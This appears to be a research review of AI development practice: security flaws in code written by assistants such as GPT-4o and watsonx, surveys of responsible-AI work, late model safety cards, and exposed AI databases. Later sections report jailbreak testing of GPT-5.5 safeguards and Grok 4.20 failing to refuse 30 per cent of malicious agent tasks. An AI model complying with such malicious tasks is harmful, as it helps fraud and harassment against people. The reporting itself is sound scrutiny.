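Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave the same 81 requests for short Python programs to seven tools: GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini, Perplexity, Phind-70B, Amazon CodeWhisperer and IBM watsonx. They searched the code for 12 common types of weakness, using an automatic code scanner for some and GPT-4o for the rest. They found at least one weakness in 73 per cent of CodeWhisperer's programs and in 85 to 90 per cent of each other tool's programs. Of the 995 weaknesses they counted, 98 per cent were of a type rated high or critical.

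These rates overstate the danger of ordinary AI-written code, because an earlier research team wrote the requests to invite such weaknesses and both ways of checking can raise false alarms. GPT-4o and Claude 3 also date from 2024, and developers at the end of 2026 have far more capable models, so the percentages are best read as a record of how an earlier generation behaved.

The kinds of weakness are more informative than the rates. The most common by far was exposure of sensitive information, and about two thirds of those cases came from a setting called debug mode. Debug mode helps a programmer test a web application by opening a console that can inspect its data and run code. On a public site, a stranger may be able to use the same console. By a rough calculation, this setting accounts for a quarter of all the weaknesses that Morkonda and colleagues found. Debug mode is sensible while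 a prototype stays on a laptop, but it becomes a serious security risk in a trial with outside users. The code CodeWhisperer generated never switched it on, so the other tools could have avoided it too.

Some programs included a comment to turn debug mode off for production. In another case the model added a comment describing its own code as "HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" The requests never said the code was only for a demonstration, but that was all it was fit for. Such comments help developers who read them, but people often use these tools to save time, and a comment doesn't prevent anyone from releasing the code to customers.

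Asking for security helped, as it had with people, though Morkonda and colleagues tried it only in examples and give no overall rate. When asked for a program that checks whether a web address responds, watsonx wrote seven lines that passed whatever the user typed straight to the operating system, so an attacker could have added commands. When told to "validate and sanitize the input", it produced 36 lines with proper checks. A general request for "secure code" worked only sometimes. The most reliable method was to name the exact protection, such as a salted hash, but developers can do that only if they already know about it.

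Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, tested whether language models warn about insecure code that developers supply. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 300 questions containing vulnerable code from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers. The answers warned about the vulnerability in only 12.6 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. In a smaller trial, adding "Address security vulnerabilities" to the question produced more warnings, but the models still missed some of the problems.

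Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people write less secure code with an AI assistant. Morkonda and colleagues cite two of them. Perry and colleagues found that developers with an assistant were more likely to write insecure code, while Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference. The second experiment used low-level exercises in C, so its result may not generalize well to web applications or chatbots.

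### Farsight, a reminder during prototyping

If developers leave out protections because they don't think of them, a tool could remind them. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built such a tool and described it in *Farsight*. It works alongside the interface where people prototype an AI application by writing a prompt, the instructions given to a language model. Farsight reads the prompt and shows news reports of past AI incidents that resemble the planned application. It also uses a language model to suggest who might use the application, who else it might affect and how it could harm them. Developers can edit or add to these suggestions.

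The researchers designed Farsight with the help of ten people who build AI prototypes, then tested it on 42 others. After using it, participants were better at identifying the possible harms of a prompt without its help. They rated it more useful and easier to use than existing resources, and said it made them think more about end users and harms beyond the immediate ones.

These results concern what people noticed and how they rated the tool. The experiment did not show that anyone built a different application, added a filter or held back a release. The password studies are a reason not to assume they would, since students who understood hashing still left it out when nobody asked for it. To test whether Farsight changes what teams do, researchers would need to give it to some teams and not others, then compare the safeguards in the versions their first outside users received.

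## What practitioners and executives report

The password experiments suggest that developers often leave out protections nobody has asked for. Most of what outsiders know about whether AI companies ask for these protections, and allow time to build them, comes from asking the people who work there.

### Low priority, with some improvement

The broadest source is a review of workplace studies by Deng and colleagues, which appeared in August 2026. They started with 45 studies they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. This gave them 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025, which they read without using generative AI. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research.

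More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in studies from 2019 and still in studies from 2025. Participants described working within timetables and budgets that product or model teams had set, which sometimes left time for only superficial bias tests. Leaders often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

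Three in four is a high share of studies, but it is weak evidence of how many companies behave this way, because a study can count when only a few of its participants made the complaint. Researchers who study responsible AI also tend to interview the people who work on it. Specialists in most fields think their own work deserves a bigger budget, and a finance director at the same company might consider the budget generous.

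The methods have limits too. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 people each. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people do their jobs, so the evidence is mostly about what people say they do. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia.

The age of the evidence is a bigger problem for generative AI. Most of the studies concern systems that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative ones. They call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The review can't establish whether these companies are worse than average because they are racing each other, or better because they employ whole teams to work on safety.

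Studies of practitioners report improvement in some areas, such as fairness testing, which checks whether a system treats some groups worse than others. In the early studies, many participants had never done any, and those who had were often reacting to a public scandal. One group of practitioners was told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than go looking for bias. In studies published after 2023, many participants described established procedures inside their companies, and some teams looked for bias while they were still deciding what problem the system should solve.

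Companies have also created specialist jobs, turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists, and set risk thresholds that a tool must meet before deployment. Some employees' performance targets now include documentation. Some leaders are reluctant to show experimental features to outside users, even in a trial, until the company has a process for managing the risks.

If these accounts are typical, companies are deferring less than they used to. Part of the change could come from who gets interviewed. As companies hired responsible AI specialists, researchers had more of them to talk to, and a specialist will naturally describe a more orderly process than an engineer who does the work on the side. One study in the review avoids this problem because Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They said that people around them were taking AI ethics more seriously, which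 suggests that attitudes changed but doesn't show that anyone did the work earlier.

Deng and colleagues report that one way the work fails is that teams do it only at the very end, or even after deployment. Companies usually bring in end users only after the main features are final, so users can report problems but have little say in the design.

### "It is just a prototype"

Sometimes people say they leave this work undone because the product is unfinished. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020), in *This is Just a Prototype*, interviewed eight people on three Finnish health-care projects. One team was building a statistical tool to detect social marginalisation, another a speech-recognition tool to help with diagnosis, and the third an indoor navigation tool. The interviews predate generative AI products in anything like their present form, so they are evidence about how people think about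 prototypes rather than about chatbots.

The researchers picked health care because they expected more attention to ethics there than elsewhere. Medicine has a long tradition of professional ethics, and Finland regulates patient data strictly. In other ways the projects resembled start-ups, with little money, tight deadlines and a working prototype as the goal. But they involved real customers, and the teams tested the prototypes in practice, so they were full trials.

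When the interviewers asked about responsibility, a developer of the indoor navigation tool answered, "It is just a prototype". The data analyst on the marginalisation project called the project's tool an experiment to show people what was possible, and added, "This doesn't really have any responsibility issues in it." The analyst did say that the tool might change how a region distributed its funds or lead a school to do something useless, but set these risks aside because "no one is going to die because of it".

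Besides calling their tools prototypes, all three teams thought of harm mainly as physical injury, concluded that their tool couldn't cause any, and looked no further. None had discussed how the finished system might affect the people it was for. The diagnostic tool could influence whether a doctor diagnosed a memory illness, and people could take its test unsupervised. Its developers thought it was enough to stress that the system only advised doctors.

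A developer on that project came closest to describing deferral, saying that the team hadn't paid much attention to data safety "yet" and that "There's probably a lot of things we have to take into account". The remark implies that data was less protected then than it would be later, and that the team was putting the work off by decision, or at least by habit. The team also knew that it held personal data. Vakkuri and colleagues don't say whether the prototype contained real records at the time, so exposure is likely but not certain.

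The navigation team dealt with the possibility of unexpected behavior by giving its system to end users to test and telling them it was still under development. Such a notice may make users more careful, but it doesn't change the system, and it leaves users to discover the failures.

The teams still usually did, or at least planned, the work that a law or ordinary good programming called for. They documented their decisions, tracked changes to the code and took pride in handling errors. Most knew that the law required them to protect personal data, and some had already taken steps to do so. They usually left out work that had no rule or familiar method behind it. For example, developers on one project thought it would be good to be able to explain the system's decisions, but managers gave them no resources for it because nobody had made it a formal requirement. The password experiments had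 a similar result.

Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that the cases showed "complete ignorance of ethical consideration", which goes further than their interviews support. They also had no finished product for comparison. The eight interviewees seemed to notice most of the ethical problems only when asked about them, so they may have cited prototype status because it was a convenient excuse. They might have ignored the same problems in a finished product and given a different reason. The study covered three projects in one country. It shows that some developers treat prototype status as permission to ignore ethical problems, but not how many do, or how differently they would act if the product were not a prototype.

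Their excuse is weak when the prototype becomes the product. Vakkuri and colleagues point out that some of the most important decisions, such as how a system learns from data, come early and are hard to undo.

### Aware of the danger, slow to start

By 2025, most people building with AI already knew that it could go wrong. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied developers who build models trained by others into their own software. They interviewed 18 developers and analysed 16 of the interviews, since the other two yielded nothing useful. They then surveyed 86 more practitioners and sorted 874 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses.

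Survey respondents were highly aware of the risks. Ninety-seven per cent rated risks in fine-tuning data (the examples a developer uses to adapt a model) as very or extremely important. Eighty-seven per cent gave the same rating to leaks of private data, and 78 per cent to harmful or biased output.

Practice was more uneven, especially at the start of a project. Most of the effort came in the middle of development, when there was something to test. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 tested their systems for failures and 11 kept refining them in response to problems. Only five looked into a model's known risks before building on it, three examined what was in the datasets, and three considered which users might be especially sensitive to the software's mistakes.

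That may not be too late if the testing happens before anyone outside the team uses the system. The main risk of skipping it early is discovering a flaw in the underlying model after building everything else on top of it. The finding about early neglect rests only on the 16 interviews, because Gao and colleagues kept their survey short by focusing on practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned.

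More than 80 per cent of the survey's respondents called security practices regular or high-priority work. Their answers may not fully match what they do, since many of the freelancers in the password experiments were wrong about their own habits. But the result is some evidence against the idea that developers see security as somebody else's responsibility.

The word "testing" also covers a wide range of effort. Some interviewees asked the model a few randomly chosen questions and looked at the answers. Others combined automatic scoring with human review of the doubtful cases. A survey that records both as testing will make practice look more uniform than it is.

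Collecting users' reports of failures was the least common practice in the survey, and about 13 per cent of respondents never did it. Several open-source developers said they released their software "as is" and rarely went back to the feedback. These findings weaken one of the better arguments for early release, that a trial can help a company find faults its own testers would miss. August and Niculescu assume this benefit in their model, but it depends on somebody reading the reports.

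Developers may also be worrying about the wrong things. They gave irresponsible or unintended use the lowest importance score of any concern, 4.21 out of 5, yet it played a part in 31 per cent of the incidents. The comparison is rough because the database depends on public submissions and news coverage, and many of its entries involve systems unlike the interviewees' own, such as self-driving cars. Still, it is easier for a team to test its model's output than to predict how strangers will use it, and problems with that use may not become visible until a trial is under way.

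Product managers, who decide day to day what a software team works on, gave a similar picture. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries, with funding from Google. About 80 per cent of the survey respondents had taken at least one step towards using generative AI responsibly.

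| Step | Share who had taken it |
|---|---|
| Considered and protected data privacy | 46.9% |
| Took training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asked about the data or model to learn its limits | 38.3% |
| Tested for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Audited generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Did red teaming or similar testing | 14.2% |
| None | 19.8% |

One person can do most of the steps near the top without asking for money or delaying a release, while those near the bottom usually need a team, special tools and a senior manager's approval. In Deng and colleagues' review, privacy also came first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' concerns, and the reviewers attribute this to privacy law.

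The table does not show that companies red-team only one AI product in seven. Just under half of the respondents described themselves as product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing. The survey also covered people who only used generative AI at work, and someone who uses a chatbot to summarise meetings has no particular reason to red-team it.

The most common difficulty in the survey was uncertainty about what responsibility looks like, which 77 per cent reported. That figure is approximate, because 27 per cent said they faced none of the listed difficulties, so a few people must have given both answers. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Jae, said many colleagues didn't know what to test or why.

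Smith and colleagues also state that some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely under the right conditions. The largest figure, 14.44, is for red teaming at companies with a policy on generative AI, and it compares odds rather than probabilities. If 5 in 100 respondents without a policy did red teaming, the odds would be 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, or about 43 in 100. Red teaming would then be about nine times as likely.

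The policy may not have caused the red teaming, since a company that already does red teaming is more likely to write a policy that mentions it. Only about 43 people in the survey had done any. The result fits the password experiments, though, because a written policy is one way for a company to ask for red teaming.

### How a launch date crowds out safety work

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of why people who know about a danger, and say they care about it, leave it until late. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies with at least 6,000 employees. They called the interviewees "ethics entrepreneurs" because these people had little formal authority and had to persuade colleagues one at a time.

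The pressure starts with launch dates, which senior leaders set partly to impress investors with a steady flow of new products. Product managers control the time and money needed to meet those dates. A responsible AI specialist who wants to test a system on different groups of people, or have a flawed dataset relabelled, usually has to ask the product team to pay for it.

Refusals were rarely hostile. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, found product teams friendly and willing in principle, but they might still tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." In such a case, the team keeps to its launch date without deciding that safety is unimportant, and it puts off the safety work because that is the only part of the plan without its own deadline.

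The timetable also affects when specialists hear about a product. Teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before deploying it, when acting on any serious suggestion meant rushing the work or delaying the launch. Specialists who had joined at the design stage reported much better experiences, because the team could still change direction easily. A late review is therefore likely to cause conflict, which makes the next team put off asking for one.

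Performance targets add to the problem because companies measure what they can count, such as revenue and monthly users, and the benefits of preventing harm are hard to count. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by limiting it. He never saw evidence that strong. The company could leave the product unchanged until somebody proved it was harmful, and it hadn't collected the data needed to prove it.

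The same targets affect individual careers. Jae told Smith and colleagues that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". A manager can have even more reason to put off safety and security work than the company does in the cost model described earlier, because a late launch counts against the manager at the next review, while an incident may happen after the manager has moved to another team.

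Responsible AI teams are also short of people. Many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe a severe shortage. Engineers are assigned to the core model first, and specialists work beyond their roles until they burn out. In Gao and colleagues' survey, 83 per cent of developers agreed that a lack of staff made failures harder to deal with, and 74 per cent agreed that a lack of money and time did. Large companies add to the problem by reorganising often. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. Specialists who depend on personal relationships have to rebuild them after each reorganisation, and sometimes repeat projects that others have already tried.

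In a large company, it can also be unclear who is responsible for safety and security work. Engineers and designers tend to see product managers as the people who decide on ethical questions. The product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as upholding standards that senior managers had set. Some assumed that a specialist team had already dealt with the matter. One, called Peter, said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

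Ali and colleagues heard something similar from Siva, a director at a large company who did not work on responsible AI. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, because every team had its own standards and the company reviewed each launch. He also said he had never noticed an ethical problem near or after a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised the algorithms in his part of the company for racial bias.

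Some companies also rely on their model suppliers to handle safety. One developer told Gao and colleagues that many people choose models from Meta, the owner of Facebook, and that "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Trusting a well-known supplier is often reasonable, since Meta has far more people to test a model than a small software firm does. But Meta can't test how the firm's own product uses the model, so that testing may not get done.

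Confusion of this kind differs from deferral because nobody chose to postpone anything. To an outsider the two look the same, because in both cases the product reaches its users without a safeguard. A company that knowingly postpones a test needs a reason to run it sooner, but a company where each team thinks another has run it needs to make a named person responsible for the test.

Someone who notices a missing check has to decide whether to say so. Sam said that calling loudly for more caution was risky because the company had no process for doing so and it meant appealing to senior leaders. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it meant getting in the way of a product launch. Dave started his company's responsible AI work but left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch.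 He would then have to be the whistleblower, he said, and "there were really no protections in place for me".

Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and members of ethnic minorities, who were also often the most committed to the work. If objecting is riskiest for the people with the most reason to do it, a company's leaders will hear fewer objections than its staff have, and may sincerely believe that all is well.

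Some specialists got around this by avoiding the word "ethics". Kate, who had worked at several companies, told product teams that she was there to help them "make a better product", and found that nearly everyone could support that. This argument works well for safeguards whose effects customers will notice, such as those that reduce false answers. It is less useful for safeguards that customers never see, and of no use when the best advice is to leave AI out of the product.

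These accounts come mainly from people in responsible AI roles. Ali and colleagues spoke to only four people who worked in machine learning without such a role, and a product manager might remember some of the same disputes as reasonable requests that arrived too late. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the worst stories may be missing. Their fieldwork began in 2022, so most of these experiences predate the rush to sell generative AI. That rush has probably made launch dates more important, though the growth of formal roles and rules since then has the opposite effect.

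Start-ups have a simpler problem: they lack time and money. In a company of five, everybody can see who is responsible for what, and there may be no launch committee to shift responsibility to. The studies of small companies in Deng and colleagues' review found founders and staff who understood why they should test for bias but were too busy keeping the company in business. One developer at a small firm told Gao and colleagues that the firm didn't have a big budget, and another said that the team had no AI safety specialist.

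Even so, some German start-ups have made ethical practices part of their routine, according to research by Sloane and Zakrzewski (2022) cited by Smith and colleagues. These start-ups treated the practices as a shared duty and drew on a German tradition of making company decisions as a group. That tradition may not transfer well to other countries, but the example suggests that a small budget only partly explains why start-ups neglect such work.

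### What executives say about security

Most of the people quoted so far have limited power over budgets. Executives have much more, and one survey of them is now standard evidence that companies neglect AI security. *Securing generative AI*, which the IBM Institute for Business Value produced with the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), states that only 24 per cent of current generative AI projects have a component to secure them. Nearly 70 per cent of the executives said that innovation takes precedence over security, although 82 per cent called secure and trustworthy AI essential to their business.

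The figures come from a survey of 200 executives in the United States that IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics conducted in the third quarter of 2023. TechTarget (2024) covered the report when it came out at a security conference the following year. The answers, more than three years old by the end of 2026, describe companies in the first year after ChatGPT appeared, when many were still working out what to do with the technology.

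IBM had published very similar results in October 2023, when McCurdy (2023) reported that 69 per cent of 200 executives put innovation ahead of security for generative AI and that 94 per cent thought it important to secure AI before deployment. The two publications probably draw on the same survey, since the number of executives, the timing and several of the results match, but neither confirms it. Treating them as independent findings may well count the same people twice.

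A press account of the 2023 results described the 24 per cent as the share of projects that would include a cybersecurity component within the next six months, but the 2024 report described it as the share of "current" projects that have one. If the press account is right and the forecast included projects that already had a cybersecurity component, at most 24 per cent of projects had one in 2023.

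TechTarget gave a third version, in which 24 per cent of respondents included security in their generative AI work. A share of companies can be very different from a share of projects. If one company has nine projects without security and another has a single project with it, half of the companies include security but only a tenth of the projects do.

Whichever version is right, a missing "component" is hard to interpret. A project may not need a separate one if it relies on the login system, network controls and monitoring that already protect the rest of the company. The IBM Institute for Business Value itself explains that a company using a finished AI service can leave the security of the model and its training data to the provider, but is still responsible for how its employees use the service. On the other hand, a project could have a component that is only one line in a planning document.

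The answers about priorities are easy to misread, because an executive can put innovation first and still spend heavily on security or believe that security should come before deployment. An executive who holds both views might reasonably let a team experiment freely for three months and then require a security review before launch. Whether that is sensible sequencing or deferral depends on what the experiment involves, which the survey didn't cover.

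McCurdy reported that 96 per cent of the executives thought adopting generative AI made a security breach likely in their organisation within three years. Those who expected a breach and still put innovation first apparently decided that being late was the greater danger, much like the company in the cost model. However, a general question about breaches doesn't show how large a loss they expected or who they thought would bear it.

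IBM and AWS both sell security products and services. Their report describes how each company can help readers, advises them to consider where partners could strengthen their security, and lists as a main finding that organisations get more than 90 per cent of their generative AI security capabilities from outside products and partners. This commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but it gives the sponsors a reason to prefer alarming questions and to put the most alarming answer on the first page.

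The survey grouped companies that were piloting generative AI with companies that were already putting it into use, which is its greatest weakness as evidence about trthe trial phase. Pilots were common at the time. In another IBM survey, of 2,500 executives, 43 per cent said their organisations were still evaluating or piloting generative AI for information security, and 46 per cent said the same for risk and compliance. Many of the unprotected projects may therefore have been small tests on invented data, where a missing security component would not be a serious fault, but others may have been pilots using real customer records.

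## What can be measured from outside: safety documents and exposed systems

Interviews and surveys depend on what people inside companies are willing to say, but outsiders can gather some evidence without their cooperation. Anyone can compare the date a company released a model to the public with the date it published the model's safety document. Security researchers can also search the internet for AI systems that their owners have left unsecured.

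### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 without a model card and labelled it "experimental". According to TIME, Google gave all of its hundreds of millions of free users access within days because it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told reporters that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming", as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the card was delayed because the release was experimental. She said Google would collect feedback, improve the model and publish its test results at the production launch.

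Google published the six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It said a fuller technical report would follow when the finished version of the model was available to everyone. According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the company called any suggestion that it had gone back on its promises "inaccurate". On 28 April it added details of specific tests, including tests for dangerous abilities, and a longer report followed in late June.

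The May revision of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that the version earlier called "Preview" was the experimental model of 25 March, which people had already been using without a card. Google had therefore not been waiting for a better version before publishing one, though it may have been finishing its tests or just the document.

### What the companies had promised

Google had made several public promises about such documents. In July 2023 it signed voluntary commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Signatories agreed to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope", covering safety evaluations, the model's limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. The text sets no deadline and doesn't define "public release".

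The scope is unclear too. The July pledge covers models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, the pledge covers nearly every major release since, but if it moves as models improve, a company can leave out any model that isn't the best in the world. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Nolan and Kahn thought the July pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had advertised as the leader on common benchmarks.

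At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other organisations made further promises, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them, though the text never defines deployment. They also agreed to be open about how they assessed those risks, unless openness would increase risk or give away commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part.

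Whether Google broke these promises depends on the promise. Google says it assessed the model before release, and nobody outside the company has shown otherwise. It published a report, so a critic has to argue that the pledge implied a deadline. Its position on outside testers was weaker. In April, Google didn't answer direct questions about government testing, and its card of 28 April mentioned external testers without naming them. By late August it had told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

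Google also told TIME that the institute received the model only after 25 March. This is better evidence of late testing than the missing card, because at least one set of tests began when the public already had access, too late for the government to find a serious problem first. Google may still have kept to the wording of the Seoul text, which asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

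On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in a letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and its volunteers asked politicians to sign. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (PauseAI UK, 2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, argues that a model is deployed "when anyone on the internet can use" it, whatever its label. The signatories asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and disclose who outside the company tested each model and when. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that it was meeting its commitments.

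The letter's definition would remove most of the ambiguity. It would still leave out limited previews and internal use, and laws define deployment differently. A company could also satisfy it by publishing a report with very little detail on the first day.

### Other late and missing documents

Like Google, OpenAI has published safety documents late. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published the system card 22 days later. In April it released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because this was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, scored higher than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

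That excuse works under the July 2023 pledge only if the "frontier" is taken to advance as newer models are released. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a safety evaluation. A model that is weaker than a company's best can still be riskier than the model it replaces, for example because it is cheaper and more people use it.

The developer Simon Willison noted that GPT-4.1 had already been through a two-week public trial before its launch, under the code name Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. OpenAI hadn't officially told users that the model was its own, so they couldn't have looked up its safety document even if OpenAI had written one.

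The table below lists these releases with some later ones, counting from the first day that outsiders could openly use each model.

| Model | First open release | Safety document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | System card | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April, fuller card on 28 April | 22 and 34 days |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | No document |
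| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | System card | At most a day |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Card published later | Unclear |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | System card | Same day |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | Card dated 7 April | 49 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 (preview) | Card published in February | Under two weeks |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Card dated 14 July | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Card dated 12 August, revised on 17 August | Same day, if the date is right |

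The Grok models come from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was calling itself SpaceXAI by July 2026. It released Grok 4 without a card, as Nolan (2025) reported at the time in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Grok 4.20 followed much the same sequence as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public used a beta for seven weeks before xAI published its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). A week later, the model became generally available on Google's cloud service, according to Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20*.

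xAI was quicker with the next two models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated six days later. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) carries the date of the launch itself. However, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* reported that the model shipped without a card. Forkast may have missed it, or SpaceXAI may have posted it later than the date on its cover. Five days after that date, the company corrected several results in the card, including some from tests on hacking, self-harm and honesty. A card that comes out on launch day can be a hurried one.

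Google's practice also appears to have improved. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro to developers as a preview in February 2026 and published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) the same month. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) dates the launch to the week ending 20 February, so any gap was short. In this case, at least, Google did not wait for general availability to publish the card.

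The table suggests that long gaps became less common between early 2025 and August 2026, but ten releases from three companies are too few to establish a trend. Most of the 2025 entries are in the table because somebody complained about them, which makes that year look worse. The improvement could also have several causes, since critics had embarrassed the companies and California had made some safety promises legally binding. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had broken that law with a new coding model.

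Safety documents published on time can still leave out a lot. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90 per cent of them, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. It measured only whether a card covered a category, so even a card that scores well may describe poor tests. The *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, judged that most of the industry was far behind the strongest companies on basic transparency. Its evidence ended in early November 2025, before any of the 2026 releases.

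### What a late document is evidence of

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, offered two explanations for Google's late and thin model card. Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or it might have finished the tests and withheld the results until the full launch. In the first case, Google would have put off safety work that could have revealed a danger to users, and in the second, only disclosure.

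Disclosure matters too, because a business that builds on a new model needs to know its weaknesses to decide which filters to add, and outside researchers can't challenge tests they haven't seen. But publishing a safety document late doesn't make the model itself any more dangerous. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared the industry's attitude to bringing a car to market first and looking into its safety later. That comparison fits a company that skipped its tests, but not one that ran them and withheld the results.

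Google's card contains some clues about which explanation is right. According to the card, an internal council reviewed the results of safety tests by evaluators outside the development team, then decided whether to release the model. If that process worked as described, Google must have done at least some testing before 25 March, though the card gives no dates for the tests, the review or the decision.

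It is harder to tell when the tests for the most dangerous abilities took place. Google sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, for example by giving attackers significant help with hacking. It also sets alert thresholds well below them. If a model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of testing will stay under the critical level. Google wrote in the card that tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

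Under this method, Google could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro, run the most serious tests afterwards and still followed its own rules. When Google tested the model, the results crossed the alert threshold for help with hacking, but not the critical level. Google responded by planning to test more often and speed up its protections. Either Google already had those results when it released the model on 25 March, or hundreds of millions of people had access before it knew that its earlier assumption needed checking.

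In April, the spokesperson mentioned two kinds of testing before release, "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", but not the tests for critical capabilities, which belong to a separate programme. The omission weakly suggests that those tests came later, but the spokesperson introduced the two kinds with the word "including", so the list may have been incomplete.

A document can also come out on time when testing is incomplete, and comparing dates wouldn't reveal this. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards before OpenAI launched the model in April 2026 but couldn't properly check the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that this configuration blocked all the serious hacking-related jailbreaks they had verified.

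It therefore helps to know which version a company tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the released version. xAI also reported most of its results for Grok 4.20 on the final version, but gave outside evaluators an early one. The evaluators' findings may not apply to the final version if later training changed the model's behaviour.

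The content of a safety document can reveal more about deferral than its date. xAI wrote that it had tested Grok 4.20 throughout training, so the 49-day gap doesn't show that it neglected testing. But the card also reports that, in one test of AI agents, the model failed to refuse 30 per cent of the explicitly malicious tasks, which included fraud and harassment. xAI wrote that it would "continue to explore additional mitigations, such as real-time safety monitoring". The public already had the model, so people were exposed to a weakness that xAI knew about. That comes closer to deferral than a late publication date does, though nearly every developer promises further improvements and xAI may not have had a monitor ready to use.

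### Keys and databases left in the open

Safety documents contain little information about whether a company has secured its databases. Security researchers can check some of this themselves. They send connection requests to large numbers of internet addresses and note which systems respond without requiring a password, or they search public code for keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach other services.

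In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot had just become famous. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz contacted the company.

The weakness and the exposure are certain, but nothing shows that DeepSeek chose to postpone the protection, and an open database is often a mistake. The chatbot also wasn't on trial in any obvious sense. However, one of the database's addresses began with "dev", a common abbreviation for a development system. If that name was accurate, DeepSeek was keeping real users' records on a system it treated as unfinished.

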